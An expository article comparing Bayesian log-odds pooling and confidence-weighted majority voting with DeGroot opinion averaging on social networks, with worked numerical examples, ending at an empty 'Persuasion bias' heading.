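# Combining beliefs and decisions on social networks: Bayesian confidence weighting compared with DeGroot averaging

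## The problem: many agents, one question, local views

In social learning, agents with different evidence about the same question learn from one another's reports or choices. The agents may be voters, foraging animals, stock traders, sensors or computer programs. Each has noisy evidence and can observe only some of the others, so no agent has all of the group's evidence. Researchers in economics, statistics, engineering and biology have asked how such agents should combine what they observe, and two kinds of answer recur. One uses Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability that determines how much each piece of evidence should change a belief. The other is a simpler rule that Morris DeGroot introduced in 1974, in which each agent repeatedly replaces its opinion with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' opinions. Comparing the two requires a common model and a standard for the best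 answer the group could give.

### The model

*Opinion Exchange Dynamics* (Mossel and Tamuz, 2014), a survey for mathematicians, sets out a framework that much of the field shares. Agents try to learn an unknown fact, the state of the world, which takes one of two values, corresponding to the hypotheses H+ and H−. For foraging animals, H+ might be that the richer feeding ground lies to the north, and H− that it lies to the south. Each agent receives a private signal, an observation whose probability depends on which hypothesis is true. The agents are the nodes of a graph, and an arrow from one node to another means that information flows that way. It may flow in only one direction, as when a reader sees a columnist's opinion but the columnist never sees the reader's. Mossel and Tamuz require a chain of arrows from every agent to every other, since otherwise some evidence could never reach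 some agents.

What an agent observes for itself is its private information. What it infers from its neighbours' reports or actions is its social information.

The signals are also assumed to be independent given the true state, and much of the mathematics depends on this. Suppose H+ is true and each agent's signal then points to H+ with probability 2/3, as if each agent rolled its own die. Someone who already knew that H+ was true would learn nothing about agent 2's signal from seeing agent 1's. Agent 1's signal is informative about agent 2's only to someone who doesn't know the state, because both signals tend to point to the truth. Karamched, Stolarczyk and colleagues (2018) make the same assumption in *Bayesian Evidence Accumulation on Social Networks*, but grant that it "is unlikely to hold in practice". According to *Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning* (2025), the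 Bayesian literature generally assumes both conditional independence and a two-valued state to keep the analysis tractable.

### Bayes' rule by counting cases

It helps to start with a count, because people handle Bayes' rule much better in counts than in probabilities. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) cites a meta-analysis in which 24% of participants solved such problems when the figures were counts, compared with 4% when they were probabilities.

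The example comes from Turing (2015), *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a wartime paper that stayed secret for decades. One man in five dies of heart failure. Two in three of those men die in their beds, compared with one in four men who die from other causes. Turing called these facts "no doubt hopelessly inaccurate". If a man died in his bed, how likely is it that he died of heart failure?

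Take 60 men. Twelve die of heart failure, eight of them in bed. The other 48 die of something else, twelve of them in bed. That leaves 20 men who died in bed, and heart failure killed eight of them, so the probability is 8/20, or 0.4. In odds, which divide the chance that a claim is true by the chance that it is false, the answer is 8 to 12, or 2/3. Before anyone mentioned the bed, the odds were 12 to 48, or 1/4. The evidence multiplied them by 8/3, and 8/3 is exactly 2/3 divided by 1/4: the probability of dying in bed if the heart failed, over the probability of dying in bed if it did not. The same count works for any hypothesis and any evidence:

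odds after = odds before × P(evidence if H+) / P(evidence if H−)

Turing then added two more clues. The man's father died of heart failure, which is true of 2/5 of heart-failure cases and 1/6 of other cases, and his bedroom was on the ground floor, which is true of 1/2 of heart-failure cases and 1/20 of other cases. If the three clues are independent given the cause of death, their probabilities multiply within each group. Their ratios therefore multiply too, giving 8/3 × 12/5 × 10 = 64, which raises the odds from 1/4 to 16.

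With many clues the products become unwieldy, and logarithms turn them into sums. Turing counted evidence in "decibans", a unit built on logarithms to base ten. Most work on networks uses the natural logarithm, ln. The log-odds of a hypothesis with probability p are ln(p/(1−p)), and the logarithm of the multiplier is the log-likelihood ratio of the evidence. In these units the heart-failure calculation reads −1.39 + 0.98 + 0.88 + 2.30 = 2.77, which is ln 16. For n signals that are independent given the state, with log-likelihood ratios λ₁ to λₙ,

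log-odds after = log-odds before + λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ

Independent pieces of evidence add when they are measured in log-odds. Log-odds of zero mean that the two hypotheses are equally likely, positive values favour H+, and negative values favour H−. Log-odds of L correspond to a probability of e^L/(1 + e^L) for H+. Log-odds of 1, 2 and 3 therefore correspond to probabilities of about 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95, and certainty would require infinite log-odds. One unit of evidence for H+ raises an undecided agent's probability by 23 percentage points, but raises the probability of an agent at 0.95 by only three. The main reason to use log-odds is that they give this evidence the same strength in both cases.

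### Belief, confidence and decision

An agent's belief is the probability it assigns to each hypothesis given its information. Log-odds express that belief as one number, whose sign is the agent's opinion and whose size is its confidence. *Asynchrony rescues statistically optimal group decisions from information cascades through emergent leaders* (Reina, Bose and colleagues, 2023) defines confidence as ln(accuracy/error rate), so an agent that is right 73% of the time has a confidence of ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1.

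Neighbours often see much less than this. Karamched and colleagues study agents that choose an option once their log-odds cross a threshold. An observer sees only an agent's decision state: +1 if the agent has chosen H+, −1 if it has chosen H−, and 0 if it is undecided. A choice reveals the sign of the agent's log-odds but does not directly reveal their size.

### Three agents on a line, and the pooled posterior

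The examples from here on use three agents in a line, with agent 2 in the middle. Agents 1 and 2 can see each other, and so can agents 2 and 3, but agents 1 and 3 cannot. The two hypotheses start out equally likely, so the prior log-odds are zero and each agent's initial log-odds are the log-likelihood ratio of its private signal.

| Agent | Sees | Initial log-odds | Probability of H+ | Log-odds after one exchange of beliefs | Probability of H+ |
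|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.73 | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 1 and 3 | −1.5 | 0.18 | 0.3 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.69 | −0.7 | 0.33 |

By additivity, an observer with all three private signals would have log-odds of 1.0 − 1.5 + 0.8 = 0.3, a probability of about 0.57 for H+. This is the pooled posterior, the standard of optimality in what follows. No rule using the same three signals can be right more often than one that picks the side the pooled posterior favours. Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, likewise measure an agent's accuracy by its distance from what it would believe if it had everyone's signals. Even the optimal choice here, H+, will be wrong about 43% of the time.

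Adding the agents' log-odds counts the prior once per agent, which makes no difference when the prior odds are even. Suppose instead that the agents had shared prior log-odds of 0.2 and reported the same three beliefs. Their sum of 0.3 would count the prior three times. Subtracting the two extra copies gives 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, so the pooled posterior now favours the other answer. In general, the pooled posterior is the product of the n individual posteriors, divided by the prior n − 1 times and rescaled, as Deshpande, Mossel and Sohn (2022) state in *Agreement and Statistical Efficiency in Bayesian Perception Models*.

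The sum of the log-odds is also wrong when the signals are not independent given the state. In an example that both Mossel and Tamuz and Frongillo and colleagues use, two agents each see one fair coin, and the question is whether the coins differ. One coin alone gives no information about this, so both agents have log-odds of zero and the sum is zero, even though the two coins together determine the answer. Frongillo and colleagues show that two agents who agree must be close to the pooled posterior if their signals are substitutes, meaning that each signal is less useful to someone who already has the other. The coins are an extreme case of the opposite, since each is useful only to someone who has the other. Duplicate evidence causes a different error. If agents 1 and 3 had read the same newspaper, adding their log-odds would count it twice.

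### Optimal locally, poor globally

The right-hand columns of the table show what happens when each agent reports its belief once and adds up what it sees. Agent 2 sees everyone, so it reaches the pooled posterior immediately. Agents 1 and 3 correctly apply Bayes' rule to everything available to them, yet both switch from favouring H+, as the pooled evidence does, to favouring H−. Agent 1 also ends up slightly further from 0.3 than it was before. Using the extra evidence was still reasonable, because over many repetitions it would make these agents right more often. But an agent's best inference from the evidence that has reached it can differ from the best inference from all the evidence.

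Another round of reports could close the gap here. Agent 2 would announce 0.3, and if agent 1 knows how the line is laid out, it could subtract its own 1.0 and agent 2's original −1.5 to recover the missing 0.8. When observations keep arriving, the agents cannot close the gap. Carpentiero, Scala and colleagues (2026), in *A Fundamental Limit in Decentralized Decision-Making*, show this with a line of three agents. Information takes two hops to travel from one end to the other, so the agent at each end always lacks the other's latest observation. They compare the best decision from the data that could have arrived with the best decision from all the data, and prove that the ratio between the two error probabilities does not shrink to one, however long the agents continue.

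Besides missing some evidence, agents can count other evidence twice. Agent 2's second report of 0.3 already contains agent 1's evidence, so if agent 1 adds that report as if it were independent, it counts its own evidence twice. Reina and colleagues call the adding rule locally optimal because it follows from Bayes' rule if an agent treats its neighbours' reports as independent, but the rule becomes unstable when repeated across a network. They contrast it with a globally optimal rule, in which agents average their neighbours' signed confidences until all agents hold the group mean. The mean has the same sign as the sum, so it yields the same choice as the pooled posterior.

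### Why the agents do not simply share everything

If the agents passed on all their evidence, the problem would be "mathematically trivial", as Karamched and colleagues put it. Each agent would forward its own signal and every signal it had received, labelled by source. After two rounds, all three agents on the line would have the same list: 1.0 from agent 1, −1.5 from agent 2, and 0.8 from agent 3. Each agent would then use the labels to remove any duplicates and add up the remaining signals.

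Carpentiero and colleagues describe this protocol and note that raw data may be private or bulky, and that each agent would need to know how everyone else's signals relate to the hypotheses. Agents can avoid these difficulties, without losing information about the hypotheses, by forwarding only the probability of each signal under each hypothesis, labelled by source. But they must then keep a separate account for every source, and few real groups do. Frongillo and colleagues observe that for two human experts, sharing everything they had ever learned "would take years". A moving herd can communicate little beyond its direction. On most networks, agents pass on a summary, such as agent 2's 0.3, which combines three people's evidence into one unlabelled number.

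### Two choices

Any account of such a group has to settle what the agents share and how they combine it.

Agents may share their beliefs or only their decisions. Mossel and Tamuz prove that if the signals are independent given the state, and the agents exchange enough to agree on a belief, then that belief is the pooled posterior. Agreement on a decision guarantees much less. In their example, a "Senate" of 100 agents pools its signals perfectly and announces only its verdict. Every agent's own signal is right with probability 2/3, so its log-odds of ln 2 (about 0.69) are too small to overturn the verdict, and everyone follows it. Adding a million more agents therefore does not change the chance of error. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, find the same contrast when agents act one after another. The belief that later agents form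 comes arbitrarily close to the truth if they can see their predecessors' signals, but its precision is bounded if they see only actions.

The agents may also add the reports or average them. On the line, adding the initial log-odds gives 0.3 and averaging gives 0.1, so both rules lead to the same choice, but averaging gives a third of the confidence. Now suppose three agents each report log-odds of 1.0. If their evidence is independent, the right answer is 3.0, a probability of 0.95. Averaging gives 1.0, a probability of 0.73, which is what each agent had from its own evidence alone. If all three are repeating one rumour, 1.0 is the right answer and adding makes them badly overconfident. The reports are identical in the two cases, so an agent can choose between the rules only if it knows something about where its neighbours' evidence came from.

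## Why log-odds are the right weight for a report

Suppose the agents' evidence is independent given the state, but each agent reports only a vote for H+ or H−. Bayes' rule weights these votes unequally whenever some voters are more reliable than others, whereas the familiar method counts them all equally.

### The weight of a vote

An agent's accuracy, p, is the probability that it votes for the true hypothesis. If H+ is true, the agent votes for H+ with probability p. If H− is true, it votes for H+ only by mistake, with probability 1 − p. A vote for H+ therefore multiplies the odds of H+ by p/(1 − p), which adds the logarithm of that ratio to the log-odds. A vote for H− subtracts the same amount. The weight of a vote is therefore the voter's confidence:

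w = ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln(accuracy/error rate)

Let x be +1 for a vote for H+ and −1 for a vote for H−. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, the votes of n agents give

log-odds of H+ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The group should choose H+ if the sum is positive and H− if it is negative. This procedure is confidence-weighted majority voting.

Meyen, Sigg and colleagues (2021), in *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting*, illustrate log-odds weighting with three students who must judge whether a suspect is guilty. Student 1 votes "not guilty" and has a 76% chance of being right. Students 2 and 3 vote "guilty", each with a 51% chance of being right. A simple majority vote would convict. But Student 1's vote has a weight of ln(0.76/0.24) = 1.15, while the other two votes each have a weight of ln(0.51/0.49) = 0.04. The weighted sum is 1.15 − 0.04 − 0.04 = 1.07 in favour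 of innocence, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.75 that the suspect is innocent.

Comparing the two ways these votes could have arisen gives the same answer. Either Student 1 is right and the others are wrong, which has probability 0.76 × 0.49 × 0.49 = 0.182, or Student 1 is wrong and the others are right, which has probability 0.24 × 0.51 × 0.51 = 0.062. Innocence is therefore 2.9 times as likely as guilt, and 2.9 is e^1.07. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, prove in this way that no rule can do better. Every pattern of right and wrong votes has a mirror image, in which everyone who was right is wrong and vice versa. Nobody can tell from the votes alone which of the two occurred, so the best rule is to pick the more probable one, which is always the one given by the sign of the weighted sum. If these three students judged many cases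 with the same accuracies, the weighted rule would be right 76% of the time and the simple majority 64%.

The weight rises slowly at first and then steeply. Near an accuracy of one half it is almost exactly 4(p − 1/2), a straight line, but the two soon part:

| Accuracy | Log-odds weight | Straight-line weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 0.76 | 1.15 | 1.04 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.60 |
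| 0.99 | 4.60 | 1.96 |

Raising an agent's accuracy from 0.90 to 0.99 makes its errors ten times rarer and more than doubles its log-odds weight. An agent that is right less than half the time has a negative weight, because its vote is evidence for the other option.

If agents report beliefs instead of votes, each report includes its own weight, which can help a lot. Suppose an agent has a 95% chance of being right on half of its questions and 55% on the rest. Someone who sees only its votes must use its average accuracy, 75%, and give every vote a log-odds weight of 1.10. If they see its beliefs, they can use 2.94 for the easy questions and 0.20 for the hard ones.

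Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush usually get the credit for the rule. Their *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982) considers groups whose members want the same outcome but differ in their ability to identify the best way to reach it, such as a firm's three department heads. *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) presents the rule as a corollary of Bayes' theorem. According to *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984), Shapley proved the rule and only then learned that it already existed in pattern recognition and automata theory, including in a 1961 thesis on making digital systems reliable. Machine-learning researchers still use it to combine the outputs of several models, as in *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025).

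### Weight and influence

An agent's weight depends only on its own accuracy, but its influence on the decision also depends on everyone else's weights. Shapley and Grofman give the example of three voters with accuracies of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70. Their weights are 0.20, 0.41 and 0.85, so the best voter outweighs the other two together and always decides. If the weakest voter improves to 0.65, its weight rises to 0.62 while the other weights stay the same. The two weaker voters can then outvote the best one, and the optimal rule becomes a simple majority.

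In a group of five with accuracies of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, either of the best two alone is right 90% of the time. A simple majority of all five is right 87.7% of the time, and the weighted rule is right 92.7% of the time. The rule gives each strong voter a weight of 2.20 and each weak voter 0.41, so the two strong voters win if they agree, and the three weak voters break the tie if they don't. Shapley and Grofman note that many other sets of weights lead to the same decisions, such as 0.32, 0.20, 0.18, 0.16 and 0.15. Rough weights are therefore often enough for an observer who only wants to make the right choice, but stating the right probability requires the exact ones.

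If all agents are equally accurate, the rule reduces to a simple majority, and the strength of the evidence depends only on the margin. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the example of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% when they split 8 to 6. Two advisers who agree, with none opposed, provide evidence as strong as that 8 to 6 split.

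### What the rule assumes

The derivation relies on even prior odds, equally serious errors, equal accuracy under both hypotheses, independent votes and known accuracies. The first three assumptions are easy to drop.

If the hypotheses are not equally likely initially, the group adds the prior log-odds to the sum once. If one kind of error is worse than the other, the group keeps the weights but moves the threshold away from zero. In *Individual Confidence-Weighting and Group Decision-Making*, an article on animal groups, Marshall, Brown and Radford (2017) note that missing a predator is far worse than fleeing from nothing. Suppose it is 20 times as bad. The group should then flee if the odds of a predator exceed 1 to 20, or −3.0 in log-odds. With even prior odds and three lookouts who are each right 80% of the time, each vote has a weight of 1.39. Three votes for "no predator" add up to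 −4.16, so the group stays. If one lookout disagrees, the sum is −1.39, and the group should flee even though two lookouts see no danger.

Accuracy may also differ between the hypotheses. Each vote still has a log-likelihood ratio, but "yes" and "no" then have different weights. For example, if a lookout calls out 90% of the time when there is a predator and 20% of the time when there is none, its call adds ln(0.9/0.2) = 1.50 to the log-odds of a predator, and its silence subtracts ln(0.8/0.1) = 2.08.

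The independence assumption is harder to give up, because adding log-odds counts shared evidence more than once. Meyen and colleagues give the example of radiologists who all read the same X-ray, so any flaw in the image affects all of them. Marshall and colleagues answer a similar objection about animals that all perceive the same stimulus by arguing that each animal's senses add their own noise, so pooling can still improve accuracy. Their argument holds for errors that arise in the observers, but pooling doesn't help when the stimulus itself is misleading.

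### Numerical estimates

When agents estimate a quantity, precision takes the place of log-odds. Precision, τ, is one divided by the variance of an agent's error. If the errors are independent and follow the normal (bell-shaped) distribution, an estimate y adds −τ(θ − y)²/2 to the log-likelihood of each possible value θ, apart from a constant. As with votes, the logarithms add. The sum is highest where the terms τ(y − θ) cancel out, which gives

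combined estimate = (τ₁y₁ + … + τₙyₙ)/(τ₁ + … + τₙ)

combined precision = τ₁ + … + τₙ

*Loss of information in feedforward social networks* (2016) uses this pooled estimate as its ideal. It is the value under which the reports are most likely, and it has the smallest variance of any unbiased estimate.

Suppose one agent judges a feeding ground to be 10 km away, with a standard deviation of 1 km, and another judges it to be 14 km away, with a standard deviation of 2 km. Their precisions are 1 and 0.25, so the combined estimate is (10 + 0.25 × 14)/1.25 = 10.8 km. Its variance is 1/1.25 = 0.8, lower than either agent's. A simple average gives 12 km with a variance of 1.25, which is higher than the first agent's variance of 1, so giving a poor estimate equal weight can be worse than ignoring it.

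The combined estimate is an average, while the voting rule sums log-odds, but the two are more alike than they look because the precisions also add. In *Gaussian Learning-Without-Recall in a Dynamic Social Network* (2016), for example, an agent's precision increases by a fixed amount with every message it receives. An agent that averaged the estimates without tracking precision would not know how much to trust the result.

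### How an agent could know its own accuracy

Many models assume that agents know how good their evidence is, whereas real agents have to find this out. In *Naive Bayesian Learning in Social Networks* (2018), for instance, each agent knows the precision of its signal.

An agent's weight can be estimated from its track record. If the agent was right k times in m attempts, the obvious weight is ln(k/(m − k)), but this is infinite for an agent that has been right three times out of three. Berend and Kontorovich start from a prior distribution over accuracies. If every accuracy from 0 to 1 is equally likely under the prior, the best weight is ln((k + 1)/(m − k + 1)). Three right answers out of three then give ln 4 = 1.39, and thirty out of thirty give ln 31 = 3.43. In their simulations with five experts whose accuracies came from this prior, the obvious weight needed about 60 past answers per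 expert before it beat a cruder one, the observed accuracy minus one half. The Bayesian weight beat both throughout, but it is guaranteed to be best only when accuracies follow the assumed prior, because no rule based on track records is best for every possible set of accuracies.

A track record requires someone to learn the right answers eventually. Without them, an agent's agreement with the majority can serve as a substitute. Grofman and colleagues call this "correcting a true-false exam without an answer key". Suppose the majority of the other agents is right with probability P, independently of this agent. The agent agrees with them if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability r = pP + (1 − p)(1 − P). Rearranging gives

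r − 1/2 = (2P − 1)(p − 1/2)

The amount by which an agent's agreement with the majority exceeds one half is therefore proportional to the amount by which its accuracy exceeds one half. If the majority is right 90% of the time and an agent agrees with it 74% of the time, the agent's accuracy is 0.5 + 0.24/0.8 = 0.8. But if most of the group shares a misconception, the method gives higher accuracy estimates to agents who conform. Agents could instead rate one another, but imperfect judges give biased ratings, as *Towards Group Learning* (2022) assumes in its model.

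Marshall and colleagues suggest a third source, the time an agent took to decide. They model an agent that accumulates noisy evidence until the total reaches a threshold for one option or the other. The evidence is strong on some questions and weak on others, and the agent doesn't know which kind it faces. In one illustration, the evidence drifts towards the truth at an average rate of either 0.5 or 0.1 per unit of time, with equal probability, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. With a threshold of 2, a decision after one unit of time has log-odds of 1.15, or a 76% chance of being right. After 20 units the figures are 0.54 and 63%. The agent has accumulated the same total in both cases, but a long wait suggests that the evidence was weak. Neighbours can also see how long the agent took, so they can estimate its confidence even if it never reports it.

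These methods estimate the normative weight of a report, which is the weight agents should give it if they want to be right as often as possible, given the report's reliability. The weight agents actually use may differ. Weights fitted to a group's past decisions would describe how the group behaves, including its mistakes. Meyen and colleagues tested whether people in groups of three come close to the normative weights.

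### Confidence in animal groups

Marshall and colleagues argue that animals in a group are rarely equally accurate, although biologists who study group decisions have often assumed they are. They argue that some species might therefore weight one another's contributions. Weighting requires extra signals and attention, so it should evolve only where the benefit is large. They expect this in small groups whose members are not very accurate on average but differ widely in accuracy. In a large group of reasonably accurate animals, a simple majority is already nearly always right.

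A caller can weight its own report by signalling how sure it is, or listeners can give more weight to callers that have proved reliable. The mathematics is the same, but the incentives differ. In an ant colony, the members' evolutionary interests largely coincide, so selection may favour honest signals of confidence. Among unrelated animals, a caller can gain by exaggerating its confidence that a predator is near, because a foraging group that believes it will flee and leave food behind. Listeners should then pay less attention to the confidence a caller expresses. Marshall and colleagues suggest that judging callers by their reliability could still be a stable strategy, because it improves the listener's own decisions.

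Marshall and colleagues cite evidence that some animals respond differently to alarm calls from unreliable callers, but also a study of meerkats in which the caller's identity made no difference. They hypothesise that an alarm leaves too little time for such judgements, and that slower decisions, such as where to move next, are a better place to look for them. They note that animals wouldn't need to compute logarithms, because even weights that rise linearly with accuracy would be better than none.

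### Miscalibrated confidence

An agent is well calibrated if it is right as often as its stated confidence implies. Suppose the three agents on the line all exaggerate by doubling their log-odds. Their reports change from 1.0, −1.5 and 0.8 to 2.0, −3.0 and 1.6, and the sum changes from 0.3 to 0.6. The group still chooses H+, but it states a probability of 0.65 instead of 0.57. The error is more serious when agents agree. Three independent reports of 1.0 add up to 3.0, which means a 1 in 21 chance of being wrong. If the agents double these reports, the sum is 6.0, and the group believes its chance of being wrong is about 1 in 400.

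A slip in Shapley and Grofman's article has the opposite effect. They describe their weights for the group of five, 0.954 and 0.176, as natural logarithms, but these are base-ten logarithms, so every weight is too small by a factor of 2.3. This doesn't change the group's choices, but anyone who used these weights to calculate the probability that a unanimous group is right would get 0.92 instead of 0.996.

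Multiplying the log-odds of every report by a common factor leaves the choice unchanged only if the threshold is zero and the prior odds are even. If the agents on the line had started with prior log-odds of −0.5, their evidence of 0.3 would give −0.2, and they should choose H−. Doubling the evidence but not the prior gives 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, and they choose H+. The factor must also apply to log-odds, because adding the same number of percentage points to every accuracy can change the choice. Two agents with accuracies of 0.74 should narrowly outvote one with 0.88, by 2.09 to 1.99. If all three add ten points and claim 0.84, 0.84 and 0.98, the single agent wins by 3.89 to 3.32.

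When agents exaggerate by different factors, the group's choice can change even if the prior odds are 1:1. If only agent 2 on the line exaggerates, by a factor of 1.5, its report becomes −2.25, the sum becomes −0.45, and the group switches to H−. Overconfidence can also make a group much less accurate. Suppose Student 2, who is right 51% of the time, always claims 80%. This claim has a weight of 1.39, more than the other two students' combined weight, so Student 2 decides every case. The group's accuracy falls from 76% to 51%, compared with 64% for a simple majority. Overconfidence does less damage in the group of five. If one of the weak voters claims 0.70 instead of 0.60, that voter alone breaks ties, and the group's accuracy falls only from 92.7% to 91.8%.

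Weights that are somewhat wrong can still be better than equal ones. In the feeding-ground example, the ideal weight on the better estimate is 0.8, but any weight above 0.5, up to and including 1 (ignoring the other agent), gives a lower variance than the simple average. *Modeling individual expertise in group judgments* (2013) finds a wide range of conditions under which unequal weights beat straight averaging, even though groups seldom recognise expertise fully. With only two voters, the weighted rule means following the more confident one, and *Joint Decision-Making in Robot Teleoperation* (2025) found that this improved accuracy when at least one of the pair was well calibrated. Listeners can also correct a bias they have learned about from experience. If they know that agent 2 multiplies its log-odds by 1.5, they can divide its report of −2.25 by 1.5 to recover the original −1.5.

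## DeGroot averaging and where it departs from Bayes

The weights derived so far apply to reports that an agent receives once. If the agents keep talking, their later reports contain one another's evidence, and a Bayesian has to work out which part of each report is new. Agents who follow DeGroot's 1974 rule average what they hear using the same weights in every round, without trying to separate new evidence from old.

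### The rule

Let pᵢ(t) be agent i's opinion after t rounds, which may be a probability or an estimate of a quantity. Agent i gives agent j's opinion a fixed weight Tᵢⱼ, which is zero if i does not listen to j. The weights that an agent gives, including the one it gives itself, add up to one. In each round,

pᵢ(t) = Tᵢ₁p₁(t−1) + Tᵢ₂p₂(t−1) + … + Tᵢₙpₙ(t−1)

If T is the matrix of these weights, with one row for each listener, the update is p(t) = T p(t−1). After t rounds, the opinions are p(t) = Tᵗ p(0).

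Suppose the three agents on the line each give equal weight to themselves and to everyone they can see. The rows of T are then (1/2, 1/2, 0), (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and (0, 1/2, 1/2). Starting from the same private evidence as before, their probabilities for H+ develop as follows:

| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.731 | 0.182 | 0.690 |
| 1 | 0.457 | 0.534 | 0.436 |
| 2 | 0.496 | 0.476 | 0.485 |
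| 3 | 0.486 | 0.486 | 0.481 |
| Limit | 0.484 | 0.484 | 0.484 |

After three rounds, the agents nearly agree and slightly favour H−, whereas the pooled posterior of 0.57 favours H+. Even a plain average of their three initial probabilities, 0.534, would have favoured H+.

### When the agents reach agreement

Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, give the conditions for convergence. If a chain of listening leads from every agent to every other, opinions converge from all starting points exactly when T is aperiodic, meaning that the lengths of its cycles have no common factor greater than one. For example, two agents who each adopt the other's opinion and ignore their own will swap opinions forever, because their only cycle has length two. Opinions in such a network always converge if at least one agent gives some weight to its own opinion,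 since that creates a cycle of length one.

Opinions can converge even when no agent gives weight to its own opinion. Suppose agent 1 averages agents 2 and 3, agent 2 copies agent 1, and agent 3 copies agent 2. The cycles have lengths two and three, so the opinions converge. If agent 3 copies agent 1 instead, every cycle has an even length and the opinions can oscillate forever.

When opinions converge in a connected network, they converge to a consensus. Somebody with the lowest opinion must listen, directly or through others, to somebody with a higher one, so the gap between the extremes closes. The speed depends on the second-largest eigenvalue of T in absolute value, which multiplies the most persistent disagreement in each round. On the line this eigenvalue is 1/2, and the gap between agents 1 and 3 halves every round, from 0.041 to 0.021, 0.010 and 0.005. Convergence is slow in societies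 made up of factions whose members listen mostly to each other.

### Whose opinion counts

The consensus is a weighted average of the initial opinions:

consensus = s₁p₁(0) + s₂p₂(0) + … + sₙpₙ(0)

The share sᵢ is agent i's influence weight. To find these shares, start the clock one round late. The opinions Tp(0) lead to the same consensus as p(0), so sp(0) = sTp(0) for every possible set of initial opinions. This requires s = sT, or

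sᵢ = s₁T₁ᵢ + s₂T₂ᵢ + … + sₙTₙᵢ

The vector s is the left eigenvector of T for the eigenvalue 1, scaled so that its entries add up to one. This means an agent is influential if influential agents listen to it. Golub and Jackson note that Google's PageRank ranks web pages by a related measure.

For agent 1 on the line, the equation is s₁ = s₁/2 + s₂/3, so s₁ is two thirds of s₂. The same holds for agent 3, so the influence weights are 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7. The consensus is therefore (2 × 0.731 + 3 × 0.182 + 2 × 0.690)/7 = 0.484. Agent 2's dissenting opinion decides the outcome because agent 2 is in the middle of the line.

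If all listening is mutual and every agent gives equal weight to everyone it hears, each agent's influence weight is the number of agents it hears, including itself if it counts its own opinion, divided by the sum of these numbers over all agents. On the line, the numbers are 2, 3 and 2, so the weights are 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7.

When listening isn't mutual, the number of people who listen to an agent can be a poor guide to that agent's influence. *An experimental study of persuasion bias and social influence in networks* (Brandts, Giritligil and Weber, 2015) uses a network of four agents who all count their own opinions and weight what they hear equally. Agent 1 also listens to agent 4, agent 2 to agents 1 and 3, agent 3 to everyone, and agent 4 to agents 1 and 3. Solving s = sT gives influence weights of 16/42, 3/42, 8/42 and 15/42. Agents 3 and 4 both have two listeners besides themselves,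 but agent 4 has 36% of the influence and agent 3 has 19%, because one of agent 4's listeners is agent 1, whom everyone hears.

### When large groups of averagers find the truth

Golub and Jackson ask when this process gives the right answer in a large group. In their model, the state of the world is a number, μ, and each agent's initial opinion is μ plus an independent error with mean zero. They call a sequence of ever larger networks "wise" if the consensus converges to μ. The sequence is wise if and only if the largest influence weight shrinks to zero.

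The reason is easiest to see when every signal has the same variance, σ². The error of the consensus is the weighted sum of the individual errors, and its variance is

σ²(s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Let m be the largest influence weight. The sum in brackets is at least m², because m² is one of its terms. It is at most m, because each sᵢ² is at most m times sᵢ and the weights add up to one. So the variance tends to zero if and only if m does.

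The simplest network on which DeGroot averaging fails is a star, with a hub and n leaves. The hub hears all n + 1 agents, including itself, and each leaf hears two, the hub and itself. Every agent weights what it hears equally. The counts add up to 3n + 1, so the hub's influence weight is (n + 1)/(3n + 1) and each leaf's is 2/(3n + 1). The line of three is the star with n = 2.

| Leaves | Hub's influence weight | Variance of the consensus | Variance of a plain average |
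|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.429 | 0.347σ² | 0.333σ² |
| 10 | 0.355 | 0.168σ² | 0.091σ² |
| 100 | 0.336 | 0.117σ² | 0.010σ² |
| 1,000 | 0.334 | 0.112σ² | 0.001σ² |

As the star grows, the hub's weight tends to 1/3 and the leaves' errors cancel out, but a third of the hub's error remains. The variance of the consensus therefore tends to one ninth of a single signal's variance, and going from a hundred leaves to a thousand reduces it only slightly.

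Golub and Jackson analyse a star network with adjustable weights. If each leaf gives the hub a weight a, and the hub gives the leaves a total weight b, the hub's influence weight is a/(a + b), which depends only on the ratio of a to b. If a and b are both 1%, the hub has half of all the influence. If a falls to 0.1% while b stays at 1%, the hub's influence weight falls to 1/11.

Influence can also build up through intermediaries. In another of their networks, the agents form a long line, and each gives a weight of 0.9 to the agent before it and 0.1 to the agent after it. Agent 1 has no one before it, so it gives the 0.9 to itself. Only agents 1 and 2 listen to agent 1 directly, but its influence weight stays at about 8/9 however long the line becomes.

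Wisdom is guaranteed if no small group receives vastly more attention from outsiders than it gives them, and if small groups spread some of their attention across the rest of society. The star breaks the first condition and the long line breaks the second. A large society can satisfy both and still have many local opinion leaders, provided its segments remain connected. But a fixed handful of pundits prevents wisdom if everyone gives them a non-negligible share of attention.

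This result assumes that everyone starts with an opinion. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) drops that assumption and finds that a network may then lose much of the available information, even if it would be wise under the standard rule.

Agents without a signal adopt the first opinions that reach them, so each informed agent's signal gains roughly the influence of the uninformed agents closest to it. In a line of ten agents where only the first two have signals, the second agent's signal gets most of the weight because it reaches the other eight first.

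### Persuasion bias

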